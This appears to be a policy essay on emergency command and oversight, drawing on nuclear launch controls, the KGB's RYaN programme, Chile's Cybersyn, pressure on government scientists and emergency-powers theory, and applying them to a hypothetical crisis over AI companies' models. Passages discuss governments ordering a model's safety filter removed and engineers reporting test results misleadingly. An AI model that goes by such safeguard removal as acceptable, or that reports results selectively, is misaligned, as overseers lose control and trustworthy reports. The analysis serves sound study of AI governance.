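A nuclear force must fire when the president orders it to and never otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet.

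The two-person rule protects against a rogue or deranged individual. In an American missile bunker, two officers had to confirm the order's code separately and then turn their keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to turn both. A second crew in another bunker normally had to do the same. The procedure takes very little time, but the second officer checks only whether the order is genuine. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

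The two-person rule also doesn't apply to the president, who has to prove his identity with a code when he gives a launch order but doesn't need a second official to agree. An AI company that requires two engineers to approve a sensitive change would get the same limited protection if the second engineer checked only that the instruction came from the chief executive.

Coded locks physically prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code held by someone higher up. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress had found a single American sentry guarding bombs on an ally's aircraft. The locks protect against theft and against local commanders acting alone. But if the people who hold the codes are dead or out of contact, the weapon cannot be used. For that reason the Navy kept such locks off its missile submarines until the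 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command so disliked the delay the locks could cause that for years it set the codes on its land-based missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denies this.

President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with the opposite danger, that a surprise attack on Washington would leave nobody alive to give an order. He turned to predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to act if a leader cannot decide in time. In 1957 he approved a policy that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. He kept the instructions secret and worried that an officer far down the chain of command might misjudge a local clash. Predelegation saves the time needed to find the president, but someone with a narrower view of events then decides whether the emergency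 is real.

Soviet leaders had the same fear, and in the 1980s their engineers built a system called Perimeter. If it lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Blair was uneasy that a launch depended on so few people and so much automation. Yet the system could also make a hasty decision less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation is assured can wait to see whether an alarm is false.

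In the 2 a.m. example, if Company A trains a less restricted model beforehand and the contract lets the agency's own staff switch to it, the arrangement resembles predelegation, because the agency could start work without finding an executive. If only the company holds the access key, the arrangement is closer to a coded lock, because the agency would first have to reach someone at the company.

### The KGB looks for signs of war

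In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that their main task was now "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The National Security Archive (2018) found the text of his speech in Ukrainian archives. Andropov announced a programme called RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. KGB officers abroad would look for signs that the West was preparing to strike, and staff in Moscow would put them together.

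As part of this effort, a special KGB unit ran a computer program meant to measure the balance of power objectively, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review declassified in 2015. The program was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when their country had become so weak that striking first might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the review's finding that the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements. The program combined them into a single figure for Soviet strength, on a scale where American strength was 100. KGB analysts regarded 60 as safe and 40 as the danger line, and by 1984 the figure had fallen to 45.

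Such a figure looks more exact than it is. People had to decide how much a factory or a missile should count, and they worked for an agency whose head already feared an attack. The model also measured only strength, and Soviet leaders needed to know whether Washington intended to attack. The agents' reports were supposed to help them judge that.

East German intelligence recorded how the KGB collected those reports. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, describes a visit to Berlin by the KGB general Lev Shapkin in August 1984. The KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYaN, including about 15 people to watch the indicators around the clock. Its officers abroad had to report on the subject every month. They received assignments based on the list of indicators rather than the full list, partly for secrecy and partly because Moscow feared that they would copy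 the list's wording into their reports.

Shapkin warned that a large number of warning signs could mislead analysts. He also warned that a real attack might produce few new signs, because a third of Western nuclear forces stood at high readiness all the time. He wanted the list cut to signs without which an attack could not happen. But an officer who had to report every month without seeing the whole list would have struggled to judge whether something he had noticed was trivial.

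In an account on the Nuclear Museum's site, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues were not seriously worried about a Western attack, but none wanted to lose standing by contradicting headquarters. So they sent the alarming details Moscow had asked for, such as lit windows in government buildings late at night. Headquarters received these reports from many cities at once and took them as confirmation. Each officer could tell himself that he was only passing on facts and that somebody in Moscow would weigh them. American government scientists have reported milder pressure to make their findings fit official expectations.

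The evidence that KGB officers were under pressure comes largely from Gordievsky. Soviet and East German documents independently confirm the programme's existence and size, and that its chiefs took it seriously, but they cannot show what an officer in London privately believed. It is also uncertain how much Soviet leaders relied on the computer. The American review called them highly dependent on it, yet in August 1984 Shapkin was still describing plans for a new division and for technology that would assess reports in real time. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, concludes that the fear of war was mostly genuine and that the Western observers who dismissed it as propaganda were wrong.

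In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of this but did not respond. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought they were right, though it said they acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". If they had raised their own alert level, the officers of RYaN, the Soviet program that watched for preparations for a nuclear attack, would have had a real sign to report.

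American analysts then made their own mistake. In two 1984 estimates, they stated strongly that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war, and they explained away contrary evidence. The board wanted such estimates to set out each plausible explanation and rate both how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Under that method, an analyst who saw a one-in-five chance that the Soviet fear was real would still have reported it to the president, because wrongly dismissing it could have led to war. A minister who hears one analyst's suspicion about Company B's model could ask for the same two ratings in ten minutes.

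### Telex machines against a strike

Chile's socialist president, Salvador Allende, nationalized much of the country's industry after his election in 1970. His government hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to design Cybersyn, a system for managing these industries. Factories would send production figures to Santiago every day by telex, a network for sending typed messages, and a computer there would check the figures for unusual changes. If a factory could not solve a problem within a set time, the system would alert the next level of management. Ministers would follow events from an operations room.

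Chilean truck owners went on strike in October 1972 over a plan for a state transport company in the far south, and shopkeepers and many professionals joined them. About 40,000 drivers stopped work in a long, narrow country that depended on trucks for food and fuel. President Salvador Allende declared a state of emergency in much of Chile. The operations room for Project Cybersyn, the government's computer system for managing state-run industry, was unfinished and the software was still on trial, but the telex machines were already in the factories.

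Fernando Flores, the official in charge of Cybersyn, helped set up a command centre in the presidential palace and used the telex network to gather news. Staff handled around 2,000 messages a day. When a factory reported that it was running out of fuel, another office could reply with the location of a loaded truck and a road that was still open. Gustavo Silva, an energy official, later recalled that the government had kept essential supplies moving into Santiago with only about 200 trucks. Silva was on the government's side, and nobody can say how bad the shortages would have been without the telexes, but fast messages plausibly made a small fleet much more useful.

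The computing side of Cybersyn contributed almost nothing, since officials found trucks by reading and answering messages. The network also could not make striking drivers go back to work. The strike ended in early November, after Allende brought military commanders into his cabinet and made General Carlos Prats interior minister. Ten months later the armed forces overthrew the government, which a system for tracking factory output could not have prevented.

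Most of the people who reported to Santiago were managers and workers who wanted the government to survive. They had good reason to report shortages accurately, since an exaggerated report might take a truck away from a neighbouring factory. Their incentives differed sharply from the KGB's. Officials in Santiago could also question a doubtful message within minutes by typing a reply.

### Supercomputers for the pandemic

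On 22 March 2020 the White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, a partnership that lent supercomputers to scientists studying the new virus. Officials and companies had organized it in about a week. The founding members were IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, two universities, five national laboratories, the National Science Foundation and NASA. Darío Gil, who now directs the Genesis Mission, ran IBM's research division at the time and helped set up the consortium.

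At the start, the consortium's members offered 16 systems with a combined speed of 330 petaflops, or 330 million billion calculations a second. Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, provided about 200 petaflops. By the end of 2020 the consortium had 43 members, including some abroad, and about 600 petaflops. It had received more than 175 proposals from scientists and taken on about 100 projects. Some groups simulated how possible drugs would attach to the virus. Engineers at Duke University modelled airflow when two patients share a ventilator.

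Scientists applied to the consortium through a single website, and a panel of experts still judged whether each proposal had merit and really needed a supercomputer. Other staff then matched it to a suitable machine, whose owner could decline. This usually took days, whereas an ordinary application for time on a large government computer can take months. Much of the time saved came from shorter forms and from reviewers who started reading at once.

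Removing the review entirely would have saved at most a few more days. A team that had found a promising compound by simulation still needed months of laboratory work and clinical trials before patients could take it. Without the panel, weak projects would have competed with strong ones for the same machines. This reasoning would not apply to a blackout, which could end before a two-day delay was over.

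The companies in the consortium gave computing time voluntarily and for free. This brought them good publicity at little cost, and no project required them to change a product or drop a rule. The consortium is therefore a good precedent for priority access but a poor one for the dispute over Claude's restrictions. It also depended on people who happened to know each other and had time to help. To avoid relying on that in a later crisis, the White House published a plan in 2021 for a standing reserve of computing power.

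### The four cases side by side

| | Nuclear warning | RYaN | Chile's telex network | Covid-19 consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commanded | The US president alone; in Moscow, the top leadership | The head of the KGB | Ministers and officials in Santiago | Government and company leaders jointly; each owner kept control of its machines |
| Who could object | Duty officers, before the warning reached the top; almost nobody after a launch order | Officers abroad, at a risk to their careers | Managers and staff at either end of the line | Reviewers and the owners of the machines |
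| How long checking took | Less than a minute for first doubts, several minutes for a firm judgement | Months or years, with no clear end | Minutes, by return message | Days |
| What the computers did | Displayed an attack | Scored the balance of power | Very little; people used the telex lines | The scientific calculations |

The shortest checks in the table were among the most reliable. In November 1979, officers found reason to doubt the warning in less than a minute, because engineers had given them a second source years earlier and nobody had a stake in the warning being right. The KGB had years to check and did worse, because its reports came from people who knew which answer headquarters wanted. Extra time helps only if people can use it to find independent evidence and are willing to report what they find.

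These cases probably make human judgement look better than it was, because a false alarm that officers failed to catch might have left nobody to report it. But the officers who caught the alarms could compare satellites, which detect heat, with radars, which detect solid objects, and one fault is unlikely to affect both. An AI company's engineers may lack such an independent check. If a model searches the grid's records and identifies the intruders, an agency could ask a second model, but developers train many models on similar data, so both could make the same mistake.

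The warning computers only advised people. Bomber crews started their engines in June 1980 because a controller ordered them to, and he was able to cancel the order a few minutes later. Even Perimeter left the last step to people in a bunker. Some AI systems can now carry out long tasks on their own, such as breaking into a computer and shutting it down. If the agency in the 2 a.m. example lets a model do this without approval, the model may disable the wrong machine before an analyst notices an anomaly.

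Governments also owned most of these systems and employed the people who ran them. Petrov and the controllers at SAC were under military discipline, and KGB officers could not resign to work elsewhere. An AI company's operators are freer to object. But many have never had to decide in six minutes whether a warning on a screen was real, whereas NORAD's staff handled doubtful signals every day.

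## Inquiries into political pressure on government scientists

An American government scientist who reports something a leader does not want to hear risks far less than a KGB officer did, but can still lose a job or a security clearance. Investigators questioned most of the people involved in one such case, a 2019 dispute over a hurricane forecast. Nobody has officially ruled on the accusation that led to the removal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025. The government took 68 years to admit that it had broken its own rules when it ended Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954.

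### Hurricane Dorian and Alabama

On the morning of 1 September 2019, President Trump tweeted that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama and several other states harder than expected. Twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that the state would "NOT see any impacts". The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) reports that the forecasters testified they had not seen the president's tweet and were answering worried callers. Phone records support their account, because four of that morning's six calls came before the president's tweet.

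Alabama's emergency officials had stopped their storm briefings the day before because the predicted track had moved east. One map showed a 5 to 10 percent chance of winds above 39 miles an hour in a small corner of the state, but the Birmingham office normally waits for 30 to 40 percent before issuing even a watch. The phrase "any impacts" was therefore slightly too strong as a statement of probability, but it was good advice for people deciding whether to evacuate.

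Trump kept raising the subject, and on 4 September he displayed an official map of the storm that someone had altered with a marker. The next evening his acting chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, emailed Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary. Ross's department includes the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the Weather Service. Mulvaney wrote that the forecasters appeared to have contradicted the president on purpose, and that Trump wanted "either a correction or an explanation or both".

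Ross was travelling in Greece. His chief of staff, Michael Walsh, texted NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, at 1.08 a.m. Washington time, but Jacobs was asleep. At about 2.30 a.m. Walsh reached Julie Roberts, NOAA's communications director. She remembers him saying that he needed the facts before the White House woke up and that jobs were on the line. He denies mentioning jobs.

Dorian made landfall in North Carolina that morning. Jacobs had planned to spend the day at the federal emergency agency but spent it in a conference room at the Commerce Department. David Dewhirst, a department lawyer, typed a public statement on his iPad and did not save earlier drafts. Jacobs, an atmospheric scientist, said the first draft he saw was inaccurate and harsher about the Birmingham forecasters than the final version, and he corrected the science. He, Roberts and two press officers objected to a sentence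 criticizing the forecasters. Roberts recalled someone, probably Dewhirst, answering that without it the statement "wouldn't meet the need". The Commerce officials said they did not remember any objection.

NOAA published the statement unsigned that afternoon, after Roberts had refused to put her name to it. In the disputed sentence, NOAA accused the Birmingham office of speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the best forecasts. Jacobs considered the sentence technically correct but thought publishing it was wrong.

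### Who the investigators could blame

Four people complained to NOAA's scientific integrity officer, who asked the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises government, to investigate. Its panel had to decide whether violations were more likely than not to have occurred. The panel cleared NOAA of silencing its scientists during the storm. It found that Jacobs and Roberts had broken the agency's ethics code by leaving the Birmingham office out of the drafting, and again by issuing a statement under pressure from outside the agency. Volz (2020) accepted all the panel's findings on NOAA's behalf in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*. CNN (2020) reported that Jacobs and Roberts both denied violating the code.

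Volz acknowledged that Jacobs and Roberts had thought the statement was a bad idea and had twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham. But NOAA's policy binds only its own staff, and the panel had no access to several of the most important participants, so it could find fault with Jacobs and Roberts but not with the officials who had insisted on the reference.

The Commerce Department's inspector general, who could question the department's officials, concluded that it had run a flawed process and made NOAA publish a statement that served neither the agency nor the public. An explanation might have satisfied the original request, and she held Walsh and Dewhirst largely responsible for turning it into a public rebuke. Her office found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened Jacobs's job, but thought it reasonable for him to infer that he had to comply. Jacobs had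 considered resigning or refusing, but decided to stay and soften the wording because he expected the department to publish something worse without him.

The inspector general cautioned that forecasters might hesitate to issue future warnings. She did not document a delayed warning, though one upset Birmingham forecaster briefly asked to leave forecasting duties. According to Government Executive's *IG* (2020), she also accused the department of obstructing the release of her full report, which the department denied.

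Nobody at NOAA received a formal penalty. According to the American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter, Craig McLean, the agency's acting chief scientist and one of the four complainants, regretted that the panel had recommended no penalty for Jacobs. The Senate confirmed Jacobs as NOAA's administrator in October 2025.

### A dismissal after a weak jobs report

Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how many jobs the economy has gained, then revises the figure as more employers answer its survey. On 1 August 2025 it reported just over 70,000 new jobs for July and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000. Hours later Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. She was less than halfway through a four-year term. Camino Gonzalez (2025) noted in *Trump fires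 labor data chief over disappointing jobs report* that Trump called the figures "rigged" without offering evidence.

Trump's main example was an overstatement of job growth by about 818,000, which he said was meant to help Kamala Harris win the 2024 election, in a post quoted in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026). This does not fit his accusation, because the bureau itself published the correction in August 2024, in the middle of her campaign. Commissioners do not compile the monthly figures and normally see them only after the staff have finished, so replacing McEntarfer could not repair a faulty estimate. But every statistician who worked on the next estimate knew that she had lost her job over a bad month.

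The White House had a better argument about data quality. Straight Arrow's *Trump claimed economic data is ‘rigged.’* quotes a spokeswoman complaining of "massive revisions", and the cuts to the May and June figures were large by historical standards. In September 2025 the Labor Department's inspector general opened a review of how the bureau collects and reports its data (Associated Press, 2025), but not of the dismissal.

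Brett Matsumoto, Trump's choice for commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), came closest to giving an official answer when he told senators in June 2026 that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the data, according to Reuters in the Miami Herald. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Straight Arrow that she and other experts were watching the figures for tampering and had seen none.

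Groshen, Bloom and their co-authors also tried to estimate the economic cost of lost trust. They measured how much uncertainty about economic policy rose after the dismissal and converted the rise into lost output. By this rough method, they estimate that preserving trust in the statistics is worth about $25 for every dollar of the bureau's budget. The figure deserves caution because the weak report and a new round of tariffs unsettled businesses in the same days, and because Groshen used to run the bureau.

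### Oppenheimer's clearance

Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. In October 1949 he chaired a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of nuclear weapons. The committee reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It advised against the effort, and most of the members gave moral reasons. President Truman went ahead anyway in January 1950.

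The Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. Its charges covered his communist friends and relatives, a false story he had told security officers in 1943, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing the following spring, the board's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to read. The FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and reported on them to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, who wanted Oppenheimer out of government.

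The board judged Oppenheimer loyal but advised, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance, partly because he had not supported the hydrogen bomb with enough enthusiasm. The commissioners dropped that reason and ruled against him by four to one, citing his character and associations. The 1943 lie, which Oppenheimer admitted, was a legitimate concern, but the commission had cleared him in 1947 with the story already in his file. It voted on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract ran out, so it could have ended his access to secrets by waiting.

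Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. She cited the commission's breaches of its own procedures and did not reconsider whether he had been a security risk.

### What scientists report about themselves

In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns against political interference in science, sent a questionnaire to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 federal agencies. About 4,200 of them, or roughly 7 percent, replied. Around 700 respondents said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase "climate change", without anyone telling them to. Somewhat fewer said someone had asked them to leave the phrase out.

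Scientists with a grievance had more reason to answer the survey, so the true share who censored themselves is probably lower than the share among those who replied. If nobody who ignored the survey had censored themselves, the true share would be just over 1 percent, or 700 of everyone invited. However, some scientists may not have replied because they feared their answers would be traced. Hundreds of scientists reported censoring themselves, but the survey cannot show how common this was.

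Surveys with better response rates have also found discontent, though about three-quarters of the scientists surveyed did not answer. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general received 4,320 replies in 2018, a 23.5 percent response rate, and 59 percent of those who felt able to judge were dissatisfied with the agency's culture of scientific integrity. In Canada, a union of government scientists surveyed its members in 2013, and 26 percent answered. About a quarter of respondents said that someone had directly asked them to exclude or alter information for non-scientific reasons.

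### How pressure could reach an AI operator

Nobody in the Dorian case ordered a forecaster to change a forecast. Mulvaney asked a question that assumed the forecasters had made a mistake, and he was not satisfied when Ross relayed an innocent explanation. In the 2 a.m. example, the leader's office might ask Company A's engineers how soon their model can find the intruders in the grid. This question also makes an assumption, that the model can find them, and an engineer who answers "by four" has accepted it. Asking her how often the model had been wrong on records like these would get a more useful answer.

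A short deadline also keeps out people who might object. The head of the Weather Service and NOAA's chief lawyer had no chance to comment on the Dorian statement. If the leader wants Company A's filter off by 3 a.m., the engineer on call may not be able to reach the colleague who designed it. There is also no time for a safety test, so the leader does not have to tell anyone to skip it.

A minister cannot dismiss a company's engineer but can have her clearance withdrawn, which bars her from working on a classified network. A court challenge would be unlikely to succeed, because American judges have mostly refused to review whether clearance decisions were justified since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The government can also threaten the whole company. Anthropic faced a ban and a threat of criminal consequences in 2026, and an engineer who remembers that may worry that her objection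 will make her colleagues lose their contracts.

An engineer might keep her doubts to herself before anyone asks, much as KGB officers in London did. An inquiry would struggle to detect this. Investigators in the Dorian case had texts, emails and phone records, but an engineer who decides not to run a worrying test leaves no record.

### Test results that outsiders cannot check

Suppose Company A has tested its model on records of 200 past break-ins, and the model identified the right machine in 180 of them. Forty of the 200 involved power grids, and the model was right in only 24 of those. An engineer under pressure could truthfully tell the leader that the model is 90 percent accurate. This would be as misleading as the sentence about Birmingham, because the model picked the wrong machine in 40 percent of the power grid cases.

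She could also repeat the test and report the best score. If a model's true accuracy is 85 percent, its scores on five separate tests of 200 cases each will vary by chance, and the highest will typically be around 88 percent. Or she could discard some failures as bad data, which is sometimes correct.

A report can become more certain as it moves up the chain of command. An engineer might write that the model has "probably" found the intruders, a manager might shorten this to "has found", and the leader might then order an attack on the machine. The judgement that a model is ready for use is even easier to distort, because somebody has to decide what counts as ready. A manager who wants to approve the model can define "ready" as passing whatever tests the staff have already finished.

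Outsiders could check the Birmingham forecast against public maps, and within days everyone could see that the hurricane had missed Alabama. Economists can compare the official jobs figures with private payroll data. To check Company A's claim, an outsider would need the model, enough chips to run it and the records of the 200 break-ins, some of which may be secret. Even then, honest engineers can disagree about which cases belong in a test, so a biased choice may look like an ordinary one. Company A could make bias easier to spot by fixing the test cases and the pass mark before any emergency. Keeping every result would also help, since investigators could not settle who had written what when Dewhirst's drafts had not been saved.

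### Protections and their gaps

Scientific integrity policies for government scientists usually cover only the agency that adopts them, as NOAA's did. Volz recommended that the Commerce Department adopt a policy covering its own political leaders. President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025) requires each agency head to assign alleged violations of its standards to a senior political appointee. In a case like Dorian, that appointee might work for the officials under suspicion. Engineers at an AI company are covered by such a policy only if their employer writes one.

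California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) contains the first American whistleblower protections written for frontier AI staff. Since January 2026, developers may not punish employees whose job is to handle serious safety risks for warning the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers about a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law does not protect contractors or employees in other roles.

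SB 53 has a larger gap when the government gives the orders. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the president lawfully orders Company A to remove a safeguard, an engineer who reports the danger may have no protection under the act. She would have to rely on California's general labour law, which protects workers who report illegal activity or refuse to take part in it. She may not know at the time whether the order is legal.

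The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover contractors. It would protect workers who report breaches of federal law or substantial dangers to public safety or national security, and a worker who won a claim could get her job back with double back pay. Staff on Pentagon contracts already have some protection when they report serious dangers or abuses connected with the contract, although the law exempts intelligence agencies.

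All these laws restrain employers, but in an emergency the pressure may come from the government, and the employer may agree with the engineer. A whistleblower law would not stop a minister from cancelling the company's contract, and a lawsuit over lost wages comes months after the model has acted.

The remaining check is professional refusal. The day after the Dorian statement, the Weather Service's leaders sent all staff a message defending the forecasts, without asking NOAA or the department for approval. Two days later their director publicly praised the Birmingham office at a conference and asked its forecasters to stand. His audience of meteorologists could judge the forecast for themselves, but an engineer on a classified network could not explain her refusal in public. Civil engineers can lose their licence for approving an unsafe bridge, which gives them a reason to refuse that a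 manager will understand. Few software engineers are licensed, so most cannot give that reason.

### Reporting facts and making decisions

Voters can remove a president but not an engineer at Company A. The engineer may also not know the intelligence behind an order. Experts have their own interests and sometimes present a preference as a technical finding. On this view, a leader is entitled to choose advisers he trusts and to act against their advice, and an official who obstructs him takes power she was not given.

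The usual reply is that reporting facts differs from deciding policy. Oppenheimer's committee kept the two apart fairly well in 1949, when it opposed the hydrogen bomb but told the government that the bomb would probably work. Truman used the estimate and rejected the advice, and the United States tested its first full hydrogen device three years later. A president who punishes scientists for their estimates will have worse information for the next decision, even if he never intends to follow their advice.

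Technical findings are not always easy to separate from judgements about acceptable risk. When the Birmingham forecasters reported a 5 to 10 percent chance of strong wind as "no impacts", they were also judging which risks people should ignore. An engineer who calls a model "not ready" is also judging how much error is acceptable. She can leave more of that decision to the leader by giving the numbers, in this case 16 wrong machines out of 40. The leader may still order the attack, because another hour without power could be worse than disabling the wrong machine.

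If the engineer then refuses to carry out the order, she is doing more than reporting facts. Her refusal is easier to defend when she withholds only her own work and the leader can ask somebody else. But at night she may be the only person on call with the credentials, which would give an unelected engineer a veto until a colleague is available.

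## Emergency powers in constitutional theory and cross-country data

An engineer who refuses an order can delay a leader for a few hours, but judges and legislators can do so for much longer. Constitutional theorists disagree about whether judges and legislators should hold up a leader in an emergency. Much of the modern American debate dates from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when President George W. Bush's administration detained terrorism suspects without trial and expanded surveillance. Economists and political scientists have since compared how countries fare when their leaders have emergency powers.

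### The case for deference

In *Terror in the Balance*, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007) make the best-known argument for letting the leader decide. They hold that the government should have wide latitude to restrict liberties in an emergency, and that judges should not second-guess its security policy. Judges would uphold any measure for which the government had a rational basis. In *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11*, Posner defines a broader version in which legislatures also defer to the executive.

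Their argument starts from a trade-off between security and liberty. The best available policies form what economists call a frontier, where a government can gain security only by giving up some liberty. An attack makes security more valuable, so on this view the government should give up some liberty for more security, then restore it when the danger passes. *Accommodating Emergencies*, an earlier article, adds that deference lets the executive act quickly, and that violations of rights become tolerable when the stakes are higher.

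The book also addresses who should choose the point on the curve. As the lawyer Aziz Huq summarizes it in the Brennan Center's critical review *Foolish Deference*, the book argues that executives make mistakes no more often in a crisis than at other times, whereas courts are more likely to strike the wrong balance in a crisis. In the 2 a.m. example, a judge who accepted this would probably let the order to switch off Company B's model stand, because one analyst's suspicion is a rational basis, though a weak one.

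The trade-off applies only if the government is already on the curve. The agency in the example asked for far more chips than its analysts could use, so a smaller order would have spared the hospitals without reducing security. Posner and Vermeule doubt that governments miss many such gains. That is plausible for a policy officials have refined for years, but less so for an order someone drafted in five minutes.

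The theory also relies on the executive's better information, which does not help a judge if the executive withholds it. In 1944 the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Government lawyers had not told the justices about a naval intelligence report that contradicted the claim, and the Justice Department acknowledged this only in 2011. More recently, the Department of War dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in mid-battle soon after it had to defend it in court. A judge who asked only for a rational basis might never have tested that claim.

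Posner and Vermeule assume that an executive's motives are no worse in an emergency than in ordinary business. A law review article on *Terror in the Balance* accepts this assumption but rejects their conclusion, arguing that judges routinely review whether ordinary agencies act reasonably and can do the same for security measures. This argument is persuasive because it holds even if the leader is honest. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, a study of 147 constitutions, gives a reason to trust executives less, since a leader who gains power from an emergency has an incentive to invite a crisis.

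Posner and Vermeule have a stronger argument about the harm a judge's mistake can do. If a court wrongly blocks an order during a blackout, people may die, while a company wrongly forced to obey can often recover its money later. The appeals court in Washington reasoned this way in April 2026, when it left Anthropic's exclusion in force. But the argument works only if judges know whom to defer to. In *Originalism and Emergencies*, Vermeule and Posner (2007) say that courts should defer to both the executive and the legislature. That was impossible in the steel seizure case because Congress had refused to grant the power that Truman claimed.

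### A deadline that gets harder to extend

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, accepts that a president must be able to act at once after a terrorist attack, but he would make the power difficult to keep. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) would let the president act alone for a week or two while Congress meets. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60 percent of the votes, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

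Under Ackerman's rule, 21 members of a 100-member chamber could therefore end the emergency after about six months. American law now does almost the opposite. A president can renew a national emergency every year with a signature, and if he vetoes a measure to end it, Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 67 senators if all of them vote. South Africa's constitution has a milder form of Ackerman's rule. An emergency lapses after 21 days unless parliament extends it, and every extension after the first needs a 60 percent majority. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, but ministers can replace them, and the parliamentary majority required never rises.

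Ackerman does not expect members of Congress to know much in the first week. He would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees full access to government documents. He assumes a president and his allies will want to keep their new powers, so the rising vote threshold gradually moves the decision on renewal to people who gain nothing from those powers.

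His rule does little about mistakes in the first days. If the leader in the 2 a.m. example shuts off the wrong model, the blackout will probably be over before Congress votes. The rule would work better against a stop order that lasts for months, because the government would have to persuade more of its opponents each time it sought an extension. It would not by itself reverse the removal of a safeguard. A model retrained without the safeguard still works after the legal authority lapses, on any machine that holds its weights, so Congress would also have to require the government to delete its copy and let someone verify the deletion.

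A fixed timetable can also end an emergency too early. In the seventh month of an epidemic, 21 senators could block an extension that doctors consider essential, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object to special constitutional rules for emergencies. They are wary of "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" and want ordinary constitutional argument to continue in a crisis. Ackerman, in *This Is Not a War*, thinks the greater danger is that presidents will call the fight against terrorism a war. Such a war has no obvious end, so the powers that come with it could continue indefinitely.

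### Practice before the emergency

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, argues that people don't have to choose between thinking and acting fast, because they act well at speed when they have deliberated and practised beforehand. Her clearest example is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which trained bystanders can give without debating the method because doctors have already done so. She also describes Swiss fallout shelters, which have places for the whole population, and Canadian villages whose residents agree in advance how they will help one another.

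In an earlier essay, Scarry compared two of the planes hijacked on 11 September 2001. The armed forces failed to stop the one that hit the Pentagon. On United Airlines Flight 93, passengers learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes, voted and attacked the hijackers within about half an hour. The plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field before reaching any target. The case shows that a group can deliberate in minutes, though the passengers had an advantage over the air force because they could see for themselves that the threat was real.

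The legal scholar Stephen Holmes makes a similar argument against Posner and Vermeule with the example of a hospital emergency room. Its staff follow fixed protocols because they are hurried and frightened, and a skipped step could kill the patient. In Posner's summary, Holmes argues that an executive free of rules will make worse choices in a crisis than one who must follow them.

CPR and emergency medicine are favourable examples for this view because doctors have seen the same problems thousands of times. After years of comparing results, the American Heart Association told rescuers in 2010 to start with chest compressions rather than breaths. Nobody has comparable experience with governments taking command of AI systems in emergencies. A procedure rehearsed for one kind of attack could waste time in another.

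But some steps would be useful in almost any AI emergency. The agency could practise calling Company A at night, find out how many chips its analysts can use, and test the less restricted model on old records. Strategic Air Command added a similar routine check after the false alarms of 1980.

Practice does not restrain a leader with bad motives, and a well-drilled staff may carry out a bad order faster. Scarry's safeguard against such a leader is the constitutional requirement that Congress vote on war. She treats it as another procedure that people should settle in advance, and she objects that nuclear weapons let one person avoid it. But a vote in Congress takes days. If an order comes at night, rehearsal can help the engineers at Company A carry it out faster, and the only restraint is a person with the authority and nerve to object.

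### Do stronger powers save lives in disasters?

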